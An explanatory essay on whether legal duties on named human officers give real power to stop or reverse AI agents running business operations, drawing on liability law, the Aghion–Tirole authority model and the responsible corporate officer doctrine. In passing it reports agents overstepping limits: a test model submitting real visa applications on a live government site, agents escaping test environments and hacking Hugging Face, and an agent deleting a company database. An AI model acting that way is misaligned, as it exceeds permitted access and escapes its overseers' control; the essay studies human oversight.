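# Can legal duties on human officers guarantee real override authority over AI-run operations?

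## AI agents that run business operations, and the case for a human who answers for them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or other software, with little human input. Companies use agents to write code, order stock, deal with customers and move money, and in a few businesses agents now make most day-to-day decisions. Some laws make a particular human answerable for what a company does, such as a director, a chief executive or a manager listed in a regulator's register. Lawmakers in places such as Argentina now propose similar duties for firms run largely by AI agents. It is uncertain whether such a duty would give the human the power to override the agents, meaning to stop, change or reverse their actions, or might only provide someone to blame afterwards.

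### What AI agents do in firms

When a user asks a chatbot for an email, the chatbot writes a draft and the user decides whether to send it. An agent with access to the mail account can send the email, read the reply and act on it. Both may run on the same model, but the agent has different tools, the software connections through which a model can read and change things outside the conversation, such as company file systems and websites. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its summary of that work, *How are AI Agents used?*, that agents can now send emails, browse the web, run code and make financial transactions, "often with minimal human oversight". The number of tools is a poor guide to how much any one firm lets its agents decide, but adoption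 is broad. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using agents in a widening range of operations.

An AI-run operation is a business activity in which AI agents make and carry out the routine decisions. Lending is AI-run in this sense if an agent scores loan applications, approves them and pays out the money, but not if the agent only scores them and a clerk approves them. Humans may still set the goals, sign the lease and handle the occasional hard case, since those decisions are not routine.

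Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, comes close to the definition. The startup Andon Labs opened it in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Within two weeks, the agent had hired staff, muddled their schedules and placed large orders the shop did not need. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also handles pricing and dealings with suppliers.

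In August Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had earlier lost track of an attendance policy that it had written itself, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Despite the headlines, Luna only recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed it and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs is also the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company had therefore kept a human check on the decision that mattered most to a human being. It is hard to know how far this carries over to ordinary firms. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup. Even if the shop is seen more generously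 as an experiment, people who run experiments watch them more closely than most managers watch their purchasing.

In another episode from 2026, an agent acted on the outside world before anyone stepped in. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, some in May and more in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. No business depended on the test, but in any firm that gives an agent working accounts, the agent could meet an obstacle during an ordinary task and get around it in a way nobody had approved.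 In a separate case, the software company PocketOS lost a database when an AI agent deleted it.

### Companies, officers and liability

The law treats a company as a legal person, separate from its shareholders, that can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. An AI agent has no such status, so when Luna negotiates with a supplier, the buyer is a company. Some people have suggested giving agents legal personality too, so that they could hold insurance and bear liability themselves, but no major jurisdiction has done so yet. *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, by the law firm Clifford Chance and the chief legal officer of the investment group SoftBank, sets out the objection that an AI cannot pay damages or go to jail, so any penalty would still fall on a human owner or an insurer.

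A company needs humans to act for it. Its directors sit on a board that sets its direction and appoints its senior managers. Officers, such as the chief executive or the head of finance, run the business day to day under authority that the board gives them. One person can be both a director and an officer. A named officer is a human whom the law or a regulator's register identifies as answerable for the company's conduct in some area, such as its handling of customers' money.

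If the company harms someone or breaks a rule, the usual result is company liability. The company pays out of its own assets, and the shareholders bear the loss, though as a rule only up to what they have invested. Under personal liability, the officer pays the damages or the fine, loses the right to hold such a post or, for some crimes, goes to prison. An officer normally becomes personally liable by taking part in wrongdoing or under a particular rule that singles officers out, not just by holding office. Duties on named officers are rules of this kind.

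Liability also varies in what a claimant or prosecutor has to show. Under a fault-based rule, the defendant must have fallen short of some standard, usually reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant owes compensation even after taking every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two textbook examples of strict liability: a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand, and a blaster whose dynamite sends rubble onto a passer-by. Many crimes require knowledge or intent, not just carelessness.

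If an officer had no means of stopping an agent, that fact is part of the defence under a fault-based rule, because the court asks what a reasonable person in the officer's position would have done. Under a strict rule, it doesn't help the officer unless the law provides for such a defence.

AI agents fit awkwardly into this scheme. Herbosch observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that they produce outcomes the people who build and deploy them cannot fully anticipate, and most claims of carelessness depend on what the defendant could have foreseen. Clifford Chance adds that employers are normally liable for their employees' wrongs, a rule called vicarious liability, but that the rule presupposes a human employee who did the wrong, and with an agent there may be none. An injured person can still sue the company for its own carelessness in deploying the agent, or the developer for a defective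 product, which narrows the gap. A revised European Union directive makes developers of defective AI systems strictly liable, but it does not help someone harmed by an agent that was working as designed.

### Why liability is a live question in the United States

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems (Stan, 2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*). In the best-known case, OpenAI agents being tested hacked into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" in an interview (described in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A week earlier, he had told a House committee that safety is best served when AI's creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken,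 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

This is now the White House's general position. Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks hold that existing liability law will work better than new rules, Eastland reports, and President Trump has suggested that the Justice Department intervene if models get out of control. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the rationale that a company expecting to pay for harm has a financial reason to test for risks and build protections before releasing a system.

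The administration has been inconsistent on liability. In March 2026 its legislative framework advised Congress against "open-ended liability" for technology firms, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In October a new White House task force threatened unspecified consequences for developers that fail to report and fix incidents. By mid-November, if a news item on a software vendor's site is right (Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*), the task force was urging agencies to limit liability for companies that report incidents voluntarily.

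It is also unclear whether existing law can do what the White House wants. There are few precedents on who pays when an agent causes damage, and both the developer and the business that deploys a model shape its behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent. Intent is hard to prove against anyone when an agent acted unprompted. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that under current law nobody may be liable for an agent's conduct, even if the same conduct by a person would be criminal.

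Members of Congress have proposed two liability rules for AI developers, one close to a fault standard and the other strict liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Hawley wants new AI regulation, which puts him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Some senators want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the users of advanced models as well as the makers (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

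Nearly all of this concerns companies, mostly those that develop models. Bessent's remark about OpenAI's management comes closest to addressing individuals, but he made it in a television interview and no rule backs it. This has even less to do with the operations manager of a retail chain that runs on another company's model. Duties on named officers would be an extra step, but the case for them rests on the same reasoning about incentives. If the prospect of paying makes a company careful, an officer who could lose their own money, career or liberty should be even more careful.

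### The argument in five premises

Why name a human at all, when the company can pay? Compensation does not require it. Clifford Chance favour compulsory insurance or a pooled fund that would pay victims without proof of fault, and a scheme like that would work just as well if nobody on earth could stop the agents. What supporters of officer duties hope to add is control. Their argument usually goes by quickly, as if accountability and control were the same thing, so it helps to write out the steps:

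1. The law can reach a named officer.
2. The prospect of sanction makes that officer demand the power to intervene.
3. The firm and its suppliers can provide that power.
4. The officer can notice trouble and act in time.
5. Courts will not excuse an officer who lacks the power.

Therefore, duties on named officers guarantee that a human has real authority to override the agents.

Suppose a retail chain uses agents to reorder stock, set prices and pay suppliers, running on a model rented from an outside developer, and the law names the head of operations as answerable for all of it. Premise 1 fails if liability in practice stops at the company, or if the firm chose the named officer because that person has little to lose. Premise 2 is a claim about psychology and bargaining. A worried officer might demand a way to halt payments, but might also ask for a higher salary, buy insurance, or write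 a careful memo and leave things as they are.

Premise 3 concerns engineering and contracts. The developer may offer no way to halt a running task, and no control panel can recover money already sent to a supplier in another country. Premise 4 can fail even with excellent controls, if the agents place four hundred orders overnight and the officer doesn't see a summary until Monday.

Unlike the other premises, premise 5 describes what happens to an officer after things have gone wrong. It supports premise 2. If courts accept "I had no way to stop it" as a defence, an officer who never asks for the power to stop it is safer than one who asks, gets it and uses it badly, so the law would reward officers for lacking that power. But rejecting the defence does not give officers that power. If premise 5 holds and premise 3 fails, the officer goes to court over something he or she could not have prevented,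 which is what critics mean when they talk of a human to blame.

Few supporters of officer duties would go as far as the conclusion that these duties guarantee real override authority. They could make the weaker claim that the duties make such authority more likely. One clear case of a diligent officer with no working means of intervening refutes the guarantee, but it barely weakens the second claim, which depends on how often officers have this authority under the duties compared with how often they would have it otherwise.

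The five premises can each hold in most cases and still not guarantee override authority. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others. All five then hold together in 0.9⁵ of cases, or about 59%. The premises are surely not independent. For example, a developer that supplies no stop control defeats premise 3 and may also give the officer the excuse that premise 5 rules out. Because such failures overlap, the true figure would be higher, though still well below 100%. A failed premise also doesn't prove that the officer is powerless, since the firm may have built a stop control for its own reasons. In that case the officer has the power, but the duty did not produce it.

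That last possibility is also a problem for the weaker claim. A company that already expects to pay for its agents' mistakes has some reason to build controls, no matter who is named on the register. Officer duties should therefore be judged only by what they add to company liability.

It would still be a mistake to dismiss the strong claim that legal duties can guarantee real override authority. A law that lets agents run a business on condition that a human answers for it treats that human as the safeguard, and so relies on something close to a guarantee, even if its drafters don't use the word. How much this matters depends on what the agents control. A shop whose agents order too many candles can tolerate a duty that only makes override authority more likely. At a bank whose agents move customers' money, a single officer who has no working way to stop them may account for most of the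 harm.

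## What makes authority to override real

An intervention counts as an override only if it changes the course the AI agent would otherwise take. An officer who reads an agent's order and approves it has not overridden anything. Neither has an officer who set the agent's spending limit last month, because the limit is part of the course the agent already follows. A human can override an agent in five ways, which differ most in what happens if the human isn't paying attention.

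| Power | What the human can do | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Refuse an action before the agent may take it | The action does not happen |
| Veto | Block a planned action before a deadline | The action goes ahead |
| Correction | Change an instruction or setting while the agent works | The agent keeps to its course |
| Shutdown | Halt the agent altogether | The agent keeps running |
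| Reversal | Undo an action after the agent has taken it | The result stands |

The head of operations at the retail chain might have to approve payments above £50,000, and might also be able to veto tomorrow's prices, correct reorder levels, switch off the agents and return unsold stock. Of these powers, only prior approval protects the chain while the officer is asleep, but it is also the slowest because the agent has to wait. The European Union's AI Act uses "override" more narrowly, listing the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output separately from the power to stop the system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage.

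An officer can hold all five powers on paper and still have little effect on what the agents do.

### The Aghion–Tirole model

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

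Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate who works for her. Together they can carry out one project or none. The projects all look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither would pick one at random. Both can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns the worth of every project with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability e.

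If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite option, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite. She accepts it because it is better for her on average than doing nothing, and she has no basis for choosing another. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is, although he has no right to decide anything.

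To write down the payoffs, let B be the principal's profit from her favourite project and b the subordinate's private benefit from his, such as easier work or better career prospects. When he gets his favourite, she receives αB on average. When she gets hers, he receives βb. The numbers α and β lie above 0 and go up to 1, and they measure how far the two parties' interests agree. Learning has a cost, written g, which rises ever more steeply with the chance of success. With p for the principal and a for the subordinate, the payoffs are:

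Uₚ = EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

Uₐ = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e)

In each line the first term covers the cases the principal decides, and the next covers the cases she leaves to the subordinate.

In this example, the head of operations is the principal and the purchasing agents are the subordinate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer learns the facts needed to decide in 5% of cases (E = 0.05) and the agents have them in 90% (e = 0.9). The officer then decides 5% of cases, and the agents decide 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. In the remaining 9.5%, neither is informed.

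The officer's legal right matters in even fewer cases than that. Aghion and Tirole point out that formal authority makes a difference only when both parties are informed, since an uninformed subordinate would follow an informed principal's advice anyway. Both are informed in 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, of cases. If the officer and the agents want the same thing in 80% of those cases, the officer overrules the agents in only 0.9% of all decisions. Removing the right to overrule would therefore leave about 99% of outcomes unchanged, if everyone's effort stayed the same.

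The officer in this example is being sensible rather than lazy. In the model, the benefit of a little more checking is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8 and e at 0.9, that is 0.28B. If the developer improves the agents until α is 0.95 and e is 0.99, it drops to about 0.06B. The officer therefore checks less as the agents get better, so the bad decisions that remain are more likely to get through.

By contrast, personal liability gives the officer more to lose, and in the model a principal with more at stake supervises more. How much more depends on the effort it takes to learn about the agents' decisions. If the agents place four hundred orders overnight, that effort grows quickly, and a heavier penalty may add very little attention. Making the orders easier to check could increase the officer's real authority more than doubling the fine would.

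The principal can also use her right without learning everything herself. If some projects would lose her money, and the subordinate can prove which ones, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled those out. An officer could likewise require a stock count with every large order, but this only works if someone other than the agent can verify the count.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who has many subordinates and so gives each less attention. They mention a view then gaining ground among lawyers, that directors should be more liable when they are involved in fewer activities, because they have more real authority over each. By that logic, an officer answering for three agents should face stricter liability than one answering for three thousand. This is fair to the officer, but it would also give firms a reason to put as many agents as possible under one officer.

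### Where the model fits AI agents badly

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people and did not extend their model to an AI agent in the subordinate's place. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that delegation theories of this kind largely predate modern AI and do not consider an AI model as a decision-maker. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) does apply their basic distinction between formal and real authority to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

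Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, also use the equations, but with the AI on the principal's side and a human as the subordinate. They find that the human makes less effort as the AI improves, and less still if the AI has the final say. In an example with the paper's simplest cost function, the AI is informed 90% of the time, and the human gets half as much from the project the AI would choose as from their own. The human then becomes informed in 55% of cases when they have the final say and in 10% when the AI has it. Formal authority therefore has some value, because people who can decide have more reason to find out. But the human in this model makes the effort to get a project they personally like, and few heads of operations have that motive when they read purchase orders.

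The model fits AI agents worst when neither side is informed. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing recommends inaction, but AI agents often act anyway, as Luna did with its needless orders and Anthropic's model did with the visa forms. The 9.5% of cases in the example where neither side is informed are harmless in the original model, but they could be the most dangerous with AI agents.

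Much of the model is also about motivation. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him stops looking for good projects, so the boss may do better to give up some control. Aghion and Tirole even show that it is optimal for her to be overloaded, because she can then credibly promise not to interfere. An AI agent doesn't need this encouragement, so there is less reason in an AI-run firm than in an ordinary one to accept an officer who cannot see what is going on.

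Economists usually assume that a subordinate's interests differ from the principal's and that pay can align them. For AI agents, Baum and colleagues replace this assumption with misalignment and drift, meaning that an agent may have picked up tendencies that depart from what the principal set out. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) holds that an AI agent has no interest of its own in gaining authority, so the gap between the right to command and actual compliance lies with whoever designs and configures the agent. That may be too confident about the agents, but it is a useful point about α. A manager can get to know a human subordinate over several years, but the developer of a rented model can change α overnight with an update.

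The biggest omission in Aghion and Tirole's model is the practical means to overrule. Their principal can always overrule once she is informed, but a head of operations might know exactly which order is wrong and have no way to cancel it.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments agreed that autonomous weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack information or be able to influence only the least important parts of the process. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

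The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies, but it was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A purchasing agent could fail in the same way if it had learned to keep shelves full and kept filling them in a branch that was about to close.

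The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody satisfies the condition.

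The retail chain could easily end up in the same position. The developer's engineers know how the model fails but regard the purchases as the customer's business, while the head of operations accepts responsibility but thinks the model is more reliable than it is. A law that names the officer ensures that the officer knows who will be held responsible, but it doesn't help the officer understand the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that tracing is about more than finding someone to blame, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm.

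Their account doesn't settle whether an officer has real override authority, because both conditions apply to the whole system. The relevant reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's, and the person who satisfies the tracing condition may work for the developer. An AI-run operation could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the officer named in the register has no control over it.

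Baum and colleagues apply the two conditions to AI agents. In their example, an agent that handles a professor's correspondence declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. The professor would object to the pattern but not to any single refusal. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a periodic review of overall patterns is too coarse. Baum and colleagues want the human to write down the agent's purposes and limits, the values it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back, and to revise this after inspecting what the agent did.

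This is a plausible way for an officer to shape thousands of decisions without reading them. It adds to the power to intervene but cannot replace it, since a rule requiring an agent to hand a decision back is useless if the officer can't do anything with it. Baum and colleagues also concede that the documents may create an illusion of control.

### Oversight is different from control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failures. Oversight reviews what has happened, or works at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. By these definitions, an officer who receives a full report every Monday has oversight but not control, though the officer may appear to be in charge. Oversight can prevent harm only if someone also has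 control. For example, an alarm about a strange payment prevents nothing unless someone can block the payment.

In these terms, prior approval, veto, correction and shutdown are forms of control, and reversal is a form of oversight. Liability is also a form of oversight, which Manheim and Homewood list among the methods that work after the event. A duty on a named officer is therefore not itself a control.

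### Five tests for a named officer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an individual supervisor is effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Self-control here means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on these conditions with advice for interface designers.

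For a named officer, it helps to divide causal power into a legal right and the technical means, because a statute can grant the right in one sentence and cannot create the means. Self-control also has two parts in a company: the officer needs time to act, and must be free to act without being punished for it. Intention drops out. It concerns whether officers want to use their power, and they could have the power without wanting to use it. This leaves five tests:

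1. Legal right: may the officer stop, change or reverse this action without someone else's permission?
2. Information: does the officer find out about the action, and know enough to see what is wrong and what would fix it?
3. Technical means: is there a control that works on this action?
4. Time: can the officer use it before the harm is done?
5. Freedom from reprisal: can the officer use it without risking their job, pay or standing?

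The legal right to override is the easiest part of authority to grant and to overrate. US agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a statement of that law that a principal's right of control presupposes a continuing capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. An officer who can neither assess nor instruct an AI-run operation therefore hardly has a right of control, even in legal terms.

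The test of technical means excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a procedure in which everyone ignores the supervisor. The easiest way for a firm to check for these is to ask the officer, without warning, to halt a harmless task on the live system, and to time how long the halt takes.

That drill would also measure part of the time test, which comes down to an inequality:

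time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

If a supplier ships an order at 6 a.m. and the officer first sees it at 9, even a perfect cancel button can't stop the shipment. Time pressure also weakens the other tests. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a decision is urgent, and approves without checking if she trusts the subordinate enough. How well people notice errors when supervising automated systems is an empirical question.

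The risk of reprisal can weaken an officer's authority to override, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on any system diagram. Manheim and Homewood list internal pressure and incentives against raising concerns among the ways supervision fails. An officer whose bonus depends on sales will hesitate to halt the agents that make the sales. If the officer is also personally liable, they risk punishment from the employer for stopping the agents and from the authorities for failing to stop them.

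An officer must pass all five tests to have real authority, and may have it over prices but not over payments. In most real cases, the answer will also be a matter of degree. When no better measure is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If the officer's dashboard covers 80% of the agents' actions and shows half of the errors among them, and the officer can fix half of those, the officer corrects about 20% of all errors.

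The number of overrides is a poor substitute for such a measure. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. They add that an informed boss may let small matters pass on purpose, which is different from rubber-stamping. A year without overrides could mean that the officer is powerless, or that the officer set sensible limits and the agents kept to them.

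### Hard cases

Suppose the head of operations can intervene only by shutting down everything. The officer has the right to do this and a switch to do it with, sees the problem in time and has the board's support. But a shutdown costs the chain £300,000 a day in lost sales, and the agents have just placed £40,000 of duplicate orders, so the officer will let the orders stand.

Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without approval, and the principal can step in later at a high cost, so she does so only when more than that cost is at stake. An officer with only a master switch therefore has real authority over disasters but not over ordinary mistakes. Personal liability complicates this, because the company bears the lost sales while the officer bears the penalty, so a frightened officer might shut down the chain over something trivial. A switch for each branch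 or type of task would be a better remedy, since it would be worth halting one branch's orders at a cost of £3,000 to stop the £40,000 mistake.

In another version, only the developer can halt a running task. Authority can be real even when it depends on other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who rely on mechanics and engineers they have never met. A pilot still has a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will allow what the job may require, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible. But the mechanics finish their work before take-off, whereas the head of operations needs the developer's help during the emergency. If the developer promises an answer within four hours and the agents pay suppliers every hour, up to four rounds of payments could go out before the developer responds.

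Baum and colleagues would hold the provider responsible when a system fails to carry out sensible instructions. Holding the provider responsible is fair to the officer, but it doesn't stop the payments. The officer passes the tests only if the contract obliges the developer to act fast enough and someone has checked that it does. The officer may also be able to bypass the developer by cutting off the agents' access to the chain's bank account, because the agents spend from that account even though they run on a rented model.

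The last officer can stop an agent at once but cannot undo its payments. If the agent makes 60 payments an hour of £2,000 each, and the officer notices after three hours that they are going to the wrong supplier, £360,000 has already gone. Manheim and Homewood observe that correcting an action afterwards works only if someone can reverse it or repair its effects, as when a bank catches a fraud early enough to reverse the transaction.

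The chain can give the officer a working veto by holding every payment for four hours, even though payments can't be reversed once released. An officer who notices the problem after three hours can still cancel all 180, and few suppliers would mind waiting until the afternoon. An agent that trades shares could not work with a four-hour delay, so its officer would have to rely mostly on limits set in advance, such as a cap on each trade and on the day's total.

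## Criminal liability for officers who could have prevented a violation

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a US court can convict an officer of a crime the officer neither took part in nor knew about. The prosecution must prove that the officer had the power to prevent or correct the violation. The doctrine applies to public-welfare offences, such as holding food for sale in a filthy warehouse. Guilt depends on something close to real authority, and courts have had to decide how much of it an officer must have.

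### How the doctrine works

The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged him and the company under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 with two counts of shipping misbranded drugs and one of shipping an adulterated drug. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. An appeals court threw out his conviction, ruling that only the company could commit the offence, but the Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four.

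Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, reasoned that a company can act only through individuals, and that everyone who shares responsibility for a misdemeanour is equally guilty of it. If officers were immune, companies could treat the fines as a licence fee for an illegal business. It did not matter that Dotterweich might have known nothing about the drugs. Because people who take medicines can do little to protect themselves, Congress had dropped the usual requirement of "awareness of some wrongdoing" and put the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Frankfurter refused to say which employees stand in that relation, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

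Three decades later the U.S. Supreme Court explained the relation more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rat and mouse droppings throughout the basement of the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park asked the company's head of legal affairs, who told him the vice-president for Baltimore was already dealing with it. The inspectors returned in March 1972 and found that the building was cleaner but still had signs of rodents.

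Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left hygiene to "dependable subordinates", and that he could have done nothing more constructive than what they were already doing. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each. An appeals court reversed because nobody had told the jury that it must find some wrongful action by Park himself. The Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three. On its account, the prosecution has to prove that:

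1. the company violated the Act, for example by holding food where rodents could get at it;
2. the officer's position carried responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly; and
3. the officer failed to do so.

This list doesn't include knowledge or intent, and an omission is enough. In most crimes, what the accused did or intended connects them to the harm, but here the connection is the officer's power to prevent it. A president who can order a dirty warehouse cleaned and doesn't has contributed to the violation. A cashier who does nothing hasn't, because a cashier can't give that order. Being president is not enough by itself, although the dissenters doubted that the jury had understood this. Justice Stewart complained that the trial judge had in effect told the jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

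Officers must look for violations and remedy them, but the Court said that their main duty is to set up measures that prevent violations. This is why the 1970 letter was such damaging evidence. Mostly the same people handled hygiene in both cities, so Park had reason to know that his system of delegation had already failed once.

### Prison without knowledge

Dotterweich paid $1,500 in fines and got 60 days' probation, and Park paid $250. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest, considered prison sentences. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was chief operating officer. Between 2006 and 2010, salmonella tests of the hens and barns were positive increasingly often, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. Federal health officials estimated that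 contaminated eggs made about 56,000 people ill that year. FDA inspectors found manure piled to the rafters in one of the company's buildings.

The father and son pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. Their plea agreements stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but that they had enough authority to detect and stop the sales if they had known. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

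On appeal, the DeCosters argued that imprisoning someone for an offence committed without knowledge violates due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary punishment. Two of the three judges rejected the argument. The lead opinion held that an officer convicted under the doctrine is punished for his own failure to prevent the violation, not for a subordinate's wrongdoing. It also called three months relatively short and noted that another appeals court had upheld the same term for a company president who sold adulterated eggs in 1943. Judge Gruender agreed with the result only because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. He read *Park* as requiring negligence and thought that prison without it would raise serious constitutional concerns. Judge Beam dissented, arguing that any crime that carries a prison sentence must require a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined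 to hear the case in 2017.

The offence can therefore lead to prison, at least for negligent officers in the Eighth Circuit's states. A first conviction under the Act carries up to a year, and a second up to three. But *DeCoster* is a poor guide to what would happen to a careful officer, because the trial judge called the company's hygiene "egregious" and found that both men knew their employees had deceived and bribed government inspectors.

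Most of the case law on the doctrine still comes from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress has also written the words "any responsible corporate officer" into the criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, although those offences require at least negligence. In the 1970s a federal court in California applied the doctrine's impossibility defence under a law that protects migratory birds. No general rule extends the doctrine to everything a company does. If a retail chain's AI agents order too much stock or pay the wrong supplier, the doctrine does not make the head of operations criminally liable, because those mistakes are not public-welfare offences.

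### The fairness objection

Justice Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, wrote that guilt is personal and that courts should not lightly impute it to someone with no evil intention. Nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the drugs. Murphy added that early drafts of the Act had covered officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden act, and that Congress had deleted the clause. A Senate committee had explained that even this clause would not cover officers who merely told subordinates to do lawful work, if the subordinates then broke the law on their own initiative. An officer who gives a lawful task to an AI agent is in much the same position.

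The objection became more pressing once officers faced prison. The Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian research organisation that filed a brief supporting the DeCosters, argued that if the sentences stood, every executive could reasonably fear imprisonment for acts outside their control.

The majority in *Dotterweich* conceded that the rule could cause hardship, but said Congress had preferred to place the risk on people who "have at least the opportunity of informing themselves" about the conditions the law imposes, rather than on a public that was "wholly helpless". In *Park* the Court added that officers take their posts voluntarily. It admitted that the duty was demanding and perhaps onerous, but held that the public could expect no less from people in charge of its food.

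The reply persuasively distinguishes an executive from a shopper, since an executive can send someone to look inside the warehouse and a shopper can't. But it assumes that the officer had a real chance to find out and to act. An officer who can neither see what the agents are doing nor stop them is closer to the shopper's position, and punishing that officer would protect nobody. Whether the doctrine is fair to such an officer depends on how readily courts accept powerlessness as a defense.

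### The powerlessness defence

In *Park*, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a powerlessness defence for officers who were unable to prevent or correct a violation. The Court said the Act requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not what is "objectively impossible". An officer who raises the defence must first produce some evidence of powerlessness. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent or correct the violation.

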